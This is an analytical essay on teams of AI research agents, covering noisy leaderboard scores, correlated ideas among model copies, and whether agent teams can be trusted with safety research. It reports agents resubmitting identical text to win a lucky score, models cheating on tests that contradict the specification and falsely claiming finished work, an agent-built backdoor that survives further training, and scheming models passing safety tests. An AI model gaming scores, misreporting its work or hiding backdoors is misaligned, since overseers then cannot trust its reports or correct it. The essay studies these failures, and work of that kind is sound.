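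Model judges often give the same output different scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, and the same version or versions scored highest every time for only 41% of the tables.

The researchers tried to intervene three times. They first left comments asking the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger edits, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. The researchers then reweighted the judges. The agents worked out that half the score now came from the debate, ran their own debates on local models, and concluded that these were noisy too. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that a person had been writing independently. The agents submitted it, but it scored poorly and they returned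 to their own text.

A rerun used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 and a different number of agents. It lasted 16 hours instead of six, with no interventions. The agents again resubmitted identical text. One called this "a near-zero-downside probe", which is correct if only the highest score counts. But one agent that restarted with an empty context began gathering data from a discussion site for alignment researchers. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score.

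The task may have encouraged the cheating. The agents had to argue for one side only, with the conclusion fixed in advance. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge that the agents may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

Instructions can work better if they come before the agent starts. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models small coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The models were supposed to follow the specification, but the task was accepted only if every test passed. Five of the seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of attempts. Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. With this instruction, no model cheated in any of the 280 attempts.

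That instruction settled the conflict and gave the agent an acceptable way to fail. Arcadia's comments left in place the original order to maximise the score. Stating the real goal in advance may not be enough either. One programmer asked Claude Fable to redraw images as polygons and told it that only a hidden test set mattered. Even so, its last 13 submissions all used the same algorithm with different random seeds. But the programmer had also required 20 submissions, so the agent may have run out of better ideas.

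### How lucky is the best of 150?

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each gets one score, equal to its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The best score will be well above the true quality, because it belongs to the method with the luckiest noise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected excess is m(n) × σ, where n is the number of methods. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for m:

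m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 150 methods, m is about 2.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 5 points better than it is.

The leaderboard will also appear to show progress even if all the methods are equally good. In that case, the tenth submission has a one-in-ten chance of getting the highest score so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number of record scores is the sum of these chances over all submissions.

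| Equally good methods | Excess of the best score, in units of σ | Expected records, counting the first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

Luck alone raises the best score, but new records soon become rare, with fewer than three in the last 140 submissions. The best score in Arcadia's first task climbed steadily, so the gains probably included real progress.

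Methods usually do differ in quality. If their true quality varies with standard deviation s, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

s² / (s² + σ²)

When the spread in true quality, s, equals the noise in the score, σ, half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. The top scorer of 150 would score about 3.7σ above average and really be about 1.9σ above it, so picking it is still a good choice. When s is only a third of σ, a tenth of the lead is real. An agent that submits small variations on the leading method makes s smaller, so rankings tend to depend more on luck late in a run.

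Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much repeated selection inflates a score. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one. Every round used the same test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

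In the worst case, the whole gain disappears when the agents are scored again. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods for improving an agent's prompts and written skills on Terminal-Bench. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores used for selection. When Zeng and colleagues scored the same versions again, eight times per task, the changes ranged from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point loss.

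### What repeat runs and a fresh test repair

Averaging r independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by √r. With one run of each of the 150 equally good methods, the winner's score is expected to exceed its true value by 2.6σ. That excess falls to 1.3σ with four runs of each method and to about 0.7σ with sixteen. Rescoring only the leaders takes fewer runs, but the new average should exclude their original scores, which were inflated by luck.

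Telling two methods apart can take many runs. Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula for the number needed per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ:

N ≈ 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × V

V is the variance of a single run's score, including differences between repeated runs of the same method. In 171 published comparisons, the new method typically led its best competitor by 3.4 points. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is typical of Terminal-Bench, confirming a 3.4-point lead takes about 23 runs of each method.

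Repeat runs don't remove errors that are the same every time. If a model judge scores confident prose higher, it will still do so on the twentieth reading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that averaging repeated grades makes them more stable but not more accurate. Likewise, repeating a test on the same few questions doesn't correct a score that is high because the method happens to suit those questions.

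A fresh test corrects that problem, because the new questions are as likely to understate the winner's quality as to overstate it. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The fresh test also can't be used to choose the winner. If researchers score ten equally good finalists on it and report the best, the reported score will again be too high by 1.5σ on average.

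Retesting on even a few new random seeds can change which method wins. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an evolutionary search reached 0.707 and a random search 0.610 on the scores that guided the search. On ten new seeds, the best random-search finalist scored 0.632 and the best evolutionary one 0.596. All three evolutionary finalists scored lower than before, while all three random-search finalists scored higher. Selecting on a noisy score doesn't explain the increase, so the new seeds may have been easier for the random-search finalists.

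Sometimes the bigger problem is that attempts are scored inconsistently. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on Kaggle competitions. When the agents scored their own attempts, using their own splits of the data, they outranked 56.8% of the other entrants after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden data, they outranked 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Choosing the final entry on another hidden set made little further difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that what earlier researchers had called overfitting was mostly noise in the evaluation.

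The obvious fix for Arcadia's leaderboard would be to score the finalists again and rank them only by the new scores. An agent could still reach the final by resubmitting until it got a lucky score, but that score would not count toward its final rank.

### When the score was already perfect

In the remaining Arcadia run, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, that would survive further training without making the model less capable. The scaffold tested each submission with a fixed round of further training. The agents' backdoors survived it from the start, which left no room to improve the score, so the agents built harder tests of their own and improved their methods against those. They eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive random further training, which the researchers judged a correct and useful result. Checking it took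 effort because the agents' descriptions had drifted into private jargon, such as a pull request that "completes the keying x meta 2x2".

The Arcadia researchers think the useless score helped because the agents, unable to pursue the task as literally stated, were free to pursue its purpose. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) fits this explanation. It describes a several-week project in which the score could still rise and the agent never questioned it, even after people reported additional measures and explained why each mattered.

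But three runs on three different tasks are weak evidence. Agents can test for themselves whether a backdoor survives more training, but they have no comparable test of whether an essay is persuasive. That difference could explain the better research even if the saturated score had no effect. The agents also kept hill-climbing, improving their methods against their own tests. And because the leaderboard score was already perfect, they couldn't raise it by resubmitting and getting lucky. The run may therefore be a reason to use better scores rather than no scores.

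The researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, and the agents again noticed that the score was saturated and built harder tests. The behaviour was evidently repeatable, but the score was saturated both times, so this doesn't show that saturation caused it. A more informative experiment would keep the task but use a harder attack from the start, so that the score had room to rise. If the agents then began resubmitting, the researchers' explanation would look much stronger.

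### How much is a check-in worth?

An agent's answer to a direct question about itself is weak evidence. The answer may depend on what the model expects the questioner to want as well as on what it has been doing. The question about competition is also leading, so an agent may blame the leaderboard only because the researcher mentioned it. The pull requests are better evidence because they record what the agent did.

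Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical workplace dilemmas they gave it, but cheated in 103 of 120 coding attempts. When it and two other models cheated, only 27% of their final reports clearly explained the conflict, although the models had nearly always recognised it in their reasoning. The study took the models' statements from answers to hypothetical questions and from final reports, and an agent may answer differently when asked about work in progress.

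Models can also learn to admit misbehaviour more often. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to write a separate confession that is rewarded only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this model was trained to confess, the figure doesn't indicate how often Arcadia's Claude agents would admit misbehaviour.

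An agent's admission of cheating is more informative than a denial. The agent that described its near-duplicate submissions as draws had no obvious reason to invent this, and the researchers could find the submissions in the record. Check-ins also revealed real work in the essay rerun after the researcher had written it off. They help researchers decide which of several hundred pull requests to read, but a good rating doesn't show that an agent behaved well. Comparing the ratings with a count of near-duplicate submissions would show how often check-ins miss this kind of cheating.

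## What parallel agents add, and how much they duplicate

Measuring what extra agents add requires comparing a team with a single agent on the same total budget. Nobody has done this for any of the teams described so far. *AutoScientists* (2026) comes closer by comparing nine agents with the single agent in Autoresearch. The nine agents organise themselves into teams, discuss experiments and regroup during a run. Both systems got the same computing power for experiments, but the nine agents used more tokens, so extra thinking could explain part of any advantage.

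| Case | Agents and models | Who sets directions | What agents share | When criticism comes | How work is scored | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 9 Claude Opus 4.6 | People give vague hints, or agents choose | Findings and code | Afterwards, from people | Gap recovered on a hidden test | Gaming the score |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 Claude Opus 4.8 per failure | Agents, after a literature review | Papers, code, leaderboard | Before the experiment | Several benchmarks combined | Crowding into one kind of method |
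| Agora | 13 workers on Claude and GPT models | Agents | One Git record | Afterwards, through reruns | Compression of 200 texts | Hardly any progress after the first day |
| EinsteinArena | Outside agents on many models | Agents and their owners | Solutions and discussion | On submission | Mostly exact checks | Near-duplicate submissions |
| Station | 6 agents on Gemini, Claude and GPT | Agents, with a Supervisor holding them to their choice | Accepted papers and forum posts | Before, during and after | No score during the run | Weak on the later steps of a problem |
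| 936-agent society | 936 agents, two thirds on Claude | People choose topics, agents choose hypotheses | Preprints, code, data, chat | Mostly afterwards | No common score | Diagnoses without remedies |
| Arcadia Impact | 4 to 6 Claude agents | Agents | Pull requests and leaderboard | During the run | Hidden data or model judges | Resubmitting for a lucky score |

Crowding is worst where all the agents can see one score. The 936 agents had no common score and had the opposite problem: their citation chains were no deeper than expected by chance. A common score seems to cause both a team's cumulative progress and much of its duplication. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the controlled trials in the 936-agent study also support it.

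### Why nine copies are not nine researchers

Suppose that n agents each propose one idea and the team keeps the best. One can write the quality of agent i's idea as

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Eᵢ

Z is the part of an idea's quality that all the copies share, such as whether the model's training happens to lead it to good ideas for this problem. Eᵢ is the part that differs between copies. If Z and all the Eᵢ are independent and standard normal, each idea's quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the qualities of any two ideas have correlation ρ.

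Z is the same for all the candidates, so picking the best one can only exploit the differences in Eᵢ. The expected quality of the best idea is therefore

√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws, the same quantity that measures how lucky the top score on a leaderboard is.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
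| 35 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.87 | 1.32 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.75, nine agents are worth less than three independent ones, and 150 are worth less than seven. Reducing ρ to 0.5 helps a team of nine as much as adding 26 agents at ρ = 0.75.

The model assumes that all the agents are equally good, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the team can recognise its best idea, though a noisy score makes this harder. It also covers only one round, so it leaves out the benefit a real team gets when one agent improves on another's result. Extreme successes may also be more common in research than a normal distribution predicts. If so, a large team would gain more than the table shows.

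Similar copies are even less useful as reviewers. If n reviewers average their marks and their errors have correlation ρ, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.75, nine copies are worth 9/7, or about 1.3, independent reviewers, whereas nine copies searching for an idea still get half the benefit of nine independent agents.

### How similar are the ideas and the errors?

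Nobody seems to have measured ρ for research ideas, so 0.75 is only an illustration. To estimate it, one could have several models each propose many ideas for the same problems, run all the experiments, and see how much of the variation in quality is between models rather than between copies of one model. So far, researchers have mostly measured how similar the ideas are in content. Similarity in content is related to ρ because identical ideas are equally good, but two very different ideas can also fail for the same reason.

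Copies of one model often repeat the same ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a finding from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) that only about 5% of 4,000 generated ideas were not duplicates. Giving each copy a different context doesn't fully prevent repetition. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one direction for each of 24 researchers, based on information about that researcher, and some ideas still recurred.

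Researchers disagree more about whether different models also think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they do, based on how similar their answers to open-ended prompts are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. Among answers that gave just one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, equivalent to fewer than two comparisons used equally often.

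But Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, and time drew some of the least diverse answers. They also found that the usual measure of similarity exaggerates how much answers converge. The original paper counts two answers as converging if their similarity exceeds 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also pass that threshold because they respond to the same prompt. Pairs in the original paper pass it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the convergence.

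*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which is closer to research, compares 11,683 ideas from human papers with ideas that nine model configurations produced from the same literature. All nine were far from the human distribution, especially in the kind of opportunity their ideas targeted. This suggests that mixing models won't reproduce the variety of a human field, though it doesn't prove that the models were close to one another, since each could differ from people in its own way.

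*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. A team that picks the most accurate models as reviewers may therefore get the least independent reviews.

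### Sharing spreads good results and bad luck

Agents that start out similar become more alike when they read the same results. Philosophers of science studied this problem in human communities before research agents existed. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever treatment had looked better so far and learned from their own outcomes and those of the colleagues they were connected to.

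In Zollman's models, sparsely connected communities of scientists took longer to agree than densely connected ones, but they were more often right. When everyone sees every result, the whole community may abandon the better treatment after an unlucky run, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. When scientists see only a few colleagues' results, a misleading result spreads more slowly, so someone is more likely to keep testing the better treatment.

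Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) argued in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that less communication makes a community more reliable only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, each experiment is small, and the treatments are nearly equal. On easier problems, full communication is just as reliable and faster. Mason and Watts (2012) also found evidence against limiting communication. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, they had groups of 16 people search a landscape for its highest points, and the better-connected groups did better.

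A small agent team comparing nearly equal methods on a noisy score fits the hard case quite well. Agora doesn't, because its evaluator always gives the same program the same score, so an unlucky run couldn't mislead the agents. Their risk was settling on a solution that small changes couldn't improve, while a better one existed elsewhere. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this situation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* and found that well-connected groups improved faster at first, but poorly connected groups found better solutions in the end.

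In these simulations, reading a colleague's result uses no resources. For a language model it uses tokens and time, which may be why Park and colleagues found that communication tended to hurt when agents had little computing time. Teams may do best with little communication when the deadline is short and a lot when it is moderate. On a very long project, delaying some of the sharing may help. Station does something like this by keeping new agents away from the archive for their first 20 ticks. Another option would be to share notes and failed attempts immediately but hide the ranking, so that agents avoid repeating experiments but don't all start from the top-ranked program. They would then need some other way to find the best program to build on.

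### A team against one agent with the same budget

Many studies that report an advantage for teams compare several agents, each making several calls to a model, with one agent making a single call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much of the advantage comes from the extra calls. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but two rounds of debate, which required more calls, lowered the agents' accuracy to 71.5%.

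This was common across the audit. The team beat a single agent's one answer in 123 comparisons, but lost its lead in 53 of them once the agent could also answer several times. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that could answer several times or had a matched budget.

Part of the reason is the cost of reading. Suppose K agents work for T rounds, and in every round after the first each reads the others' latest messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that this costs as many tokens as

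KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With r = 0.5 and two rounds, five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers and nine agents as much as 54. The cost per agent rises from four answers to six, because each has more colleagues to read.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents see the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion can still help, but only by using more computation. But the proof assumes that the agents get no outside feedback, and a research agent gets feedback from every experiment. If one agent has trained a model for two hours, the result is new to the others, and reading it takes much less time and computation than repeating the run. This is the best theoretical reason to expect more from a shared forum than from a debate.

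But agents with different information may not use it. In an experiment with an open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions among several agents, and the agents did worse than guessing when they debated the answers.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single agent did at least as well, unless its ability to use its context deteriorated past a certain point. An agent that has accumulated days of logs may well reach that point. Besides using a team, one remedy is to start each round in a fresh session with a memory file, as Chen and colleagues did.

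Most of these tests involve answering questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used tasks where agents have to act and respond to what happens, such as browsing the web or fixing software. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team design, and gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps. The results depended heavily on the task:

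| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Business software | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The percentages are changes relative to a single agent's score. In the financial tasks, agents could search news and company filings at the same time. The planning tasks mostly required a short series of steps. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting.

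Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Their newest models were from 2025, and current models would pass that threshold on many more tasks, so teams may now help on fewer of them. But their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide at best. Teams also used more than single agents despite having equal limits, with centrally coordinated teams having an overhead of 285% compared with a single agent.

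Teams whose members worked independently had the worst results on planning and web browsing. In those teams, a program joined all the answers together without comparing them. On a scored research problem, by contrast, independent search helps because the team can keep the best attempt and discard the rest.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested two team designs on a version of the Autoresearch task. In one, three agents proposed changes separately and a coordinator tried to combine the successful ones. In the other, three specialists took turns editing one program before it ran. With five-minute training runs, the separate agents improved the program seven times in 50 rounds, and the specialists improved it three times. But the separate agents could start up to four training runs per round, while the specialists normally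 started one, so the result doesn't show that the separate agents used computing time better.

The three separate agents, which all had the same job, also kept reducing the width of one part of the network, from 4 times the base size down to 0.75 times. The three specialists, which had different jobs, made fewer but more varied changes, such as adjusting the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule together. However, programs that several agents had edited were more likely to crash.

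### Work that splits and work that doesn't

OpenAI's study of brain cells suits a large team much better. Shi, Korshunova and colleagues built an atlas of what happens in mouse brains when researchers disrupt particular genes, described in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026). The atlas covers 1,947 disruptions and more than 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* that agents had searched the atlas for connections worth testing. The 1,946 agents, which ran on the model GPT-Rosalind, compared the effects of the disruptions with the scientific literature and finished in 32 minutes.

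An agent can interpret one gene without waiting for the results on another. Similarity between agents also matters less here, because the agents work on different genes. But if the model tends to misread one kind of evidence, it can make the same mistake for hundreds of genes.

Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the team and which from a single agent. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. The experts judged the reports but did not check the biology in a laboratory. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent 11, so the preference may mostly reflect how much literature each had covered. The claim that the work would take a person months to a year is based on assumed reading times, and nobody timed a person doing it.

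Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computer engineering, shows how much a team can save when only part of the work splits. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n agents finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.01, 1,946 agents are about 95 times as fast as one. With s = 0.5, nine agents are 1.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can do more than double the speed.

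The agents had to write the 73 modules in Agora's chain in order, so they could work in parallel only by trying several candidates for the next step at once. The gain from choosing the best candidate at each step depends on ρ.

Even so, parallel work can save a lot of time when each experiment is slow. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes agents that develop control programs for robots, with one agent per robot and shared code in Git. Adding more pairs of agents and robots led to a successful program much sooner, because the trials take place in the physical world and more reasoning by an agent doesn't shorten them. One agent could in principle run all the robots, but agents have not been good at this. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists difficulty coordinating parallel experiments among the common failures of single research agents. It tested models from 2025, and newer ones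 may do better.

The best team size also depends on whether the goal is to reduce tokens per agent or total tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall.

### Mixed models

The correlation model gives a rough estimate of the gain from mixing models. Suppose nine agents come from three model families, with a correlation of 0.75 within a family and 0.5 between families. The expected best idea is then about 0.95 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.74 for nine copies of one model. This gain is useful, but it assumes all three families are equally good. If the second and third are clearly weaker, their extra variety may not make up for their lower quality.

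Mixing different models may become more useful over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in model releases from 2024 to 2026. Texts from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while texts from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. But the paper also found that texts from 18 current models mostly have similar content in different words, which won't help a research team that needs different ideas.

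*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) used two safeguards against duplication. Two different models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched in parallel, and a filter removed nearly identical experiments before they ran. The filter saves computing time when both models have the same idea, but it doesn't generate new ideas.

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made answers more diverse. In a team, this effect may fade once all the agents can see what works. It faded when Chen and colleagues used complete proposals, but not when Wen and colleagues used vague hints.

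### Competing for grants

Asaria and colleagues try to keep agents from duplicating work by controlling their funding. In their system, Research City, a human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget. A few hundred agents act as principal investigators, and each decides whether to submit a proposal or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three model judges score the proposals separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. The agents with the best proposals receive computing credit, and each directs a group of around a hundred agents.

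The principal investigators have different roles. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute what others have found. The labs present their results at occasional conferences, which gives them time to test different approaches before everyone sees which one is ahead.

The idea of mavericks comes from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), which simulated scientists exploring an unknown landscape. Mavericks, who avoided other people's approaches, made much more progress than followers. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) replied that this depends on the shape of the landscape and the followers' programming. Thoma (2015) found that a mixture of mavericks and followers helps if scientists can see and move beyond their immediate surroundings. A language model that has read the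 literature can do so fairly easily, so Thoma's more favourable result may apply.

Research City's early results are mixed. The mayor asked for better ways to pretrain language models without naming a technique, and the labs converged on growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. Different roles and competing proposals evidently didn't prevent this overlap. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge scored the same proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues say either the judge was too harsh or few proposals were bold.

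The grants did pay for some agents to check an idea that many were pursuing, which is a useful kind of duplication. A lab that had not worked on the original result won funding to rebuild the experiment and include the computing used to train the small model. It reported that growing a model from a small one reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs tested the claim separately and did not all agree, so the mayor has announced another round to settle it.

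Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a planned team or an unorganised one on the same budget. Because proposals are easy to produce, the system can also attract too many of them, and one small call drew nearly a hundred. If one model plays all the judges, they may all favour the kinds of proposals that the applicants tend to write.

### Racing for credit

Competition for priority could also spread agents out. Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may divide the work better than scientists who only want the truth. Suppose that direction A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) if n agents pursue it, and direction B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If each of nine agents picks the more promising direction, they all choose A, and the team has a 60% chance of success. Putting six agents on A and three on B raises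 the chance of at least one success to about 70%, if the two directions are independent.

Suppose that only the first agent to succeed gets credit, and that all agents working on the same direction are equally likely to be first. With seven agents on A and two on B, each agent on A has an 8.5% chance of credit. An agent that moved from A to B would have an 8.8% chance, so one switches. With six on A and three on B, no agent gains by moving, and this split is almost exactly the best one for the team.

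Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, objected that the scientists in Kitcher's model know too much about how promising each direction is and how many others are working on it. Agents can learn roughly who is doing what from a shared record, if they reread it often enough. But they still have to guess how promising a direction is, and copies of one model will tend to make similar guesses.

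A race gives agents a reason to hide unfinished work, as EinsteinArena's leaderboard does. It also needs a reliable way to pick the winner, which a noisy score can't provide.

Kitcher's scientists need an incentive because nobody can order them to work on the less promising direction. Someone who runs nine copies of a model can assign six to A and three to B. Asaria and colleagues object that a planner would have to know in advance which questions will be productive, and that in human science this knowledge is scattered among many people. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so a planner loses little by assigning their first directions. The planner's disadvantage grows during the run, as each agent learns from experiments whose results the planner has not read.

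## Whether agent teams can be trusted with safety research

In most fields, a team of agents that settles on a wrong idea wastes time and money until a later experiment exposes the mistake. If the team's task is to show that a new AI model is safe, people may not discover the mistake until after a company has deployed the model. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case even if none of them intends to deceive.

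### How honest agents could mislead

Several researchers have proposed a plan in which copies of today's agent work with people to study the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agents, and they help assess the generation after them. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

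Scheming agents could sabotage this plan, or the researchers could fail to make the next model safe and know they failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and consider researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded.

Their first premise is that safety research depends on judgements with no clear test of success. Someone improving a model's maths can train it, test it and adjust the training. A safety researcher can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much these reveal about the real case. Even in routine work, such as searching for bad behaviour, an agent has to decide what to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

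The next premise is that people get some of these judgements systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. A safety team that is too optimistic may not get another try, so its agents would have to judge well the first time.

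This premise is more convincing for the final decision to deploy a model than for everyday research. A bad training method tried on a small model harms nobody, and researchers can learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but doubt that solutions tested on weaker models will carry over to models more capable than people. Much depends on whether dangerous behaviour appears gradually, so that researchers can learn from milder failures, or all at once.

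The remaining premise is that agents' errors are harder to find than people's. Some will be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher is unlikely to make. Agents also write more than people can read closely, and they may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. Training makes this worse because it rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.

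Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training removes errors at the same rates, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, of which the reviewers find 9 and miss 41. The number they find has fallen by 82% but the number they miss by only 18%, so the research has improved, but much less than it seems to have. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' research could contain more undetected errors than people's, but for that to happen, the agents would also have to make new kinds of error or produce much more work.

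Current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these errors, so the figures are weak evidence that agents' errors are hard to find.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety case combines many studies, and it can be wrong even if each study is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory would undermine them all.

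Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher initially gives a model a 50% chance of scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a safe model passes 80% of the time and a scheming model passes 40% of the time. A pass therefore doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent passes multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test as often as a safe one. The probability of ten passes is then:

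Safe model: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Scheming model: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108

Ten passes now improve the odds only about tenfold, and the chance of scheming is still 9.2%.

| Papers, all reporting a pass | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

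After the first ten papers, another ninety of the same kind make almost no difference. Passing one equally good test that doesn't depend on the theory would cut the chance from 9.2% to 4.8%.

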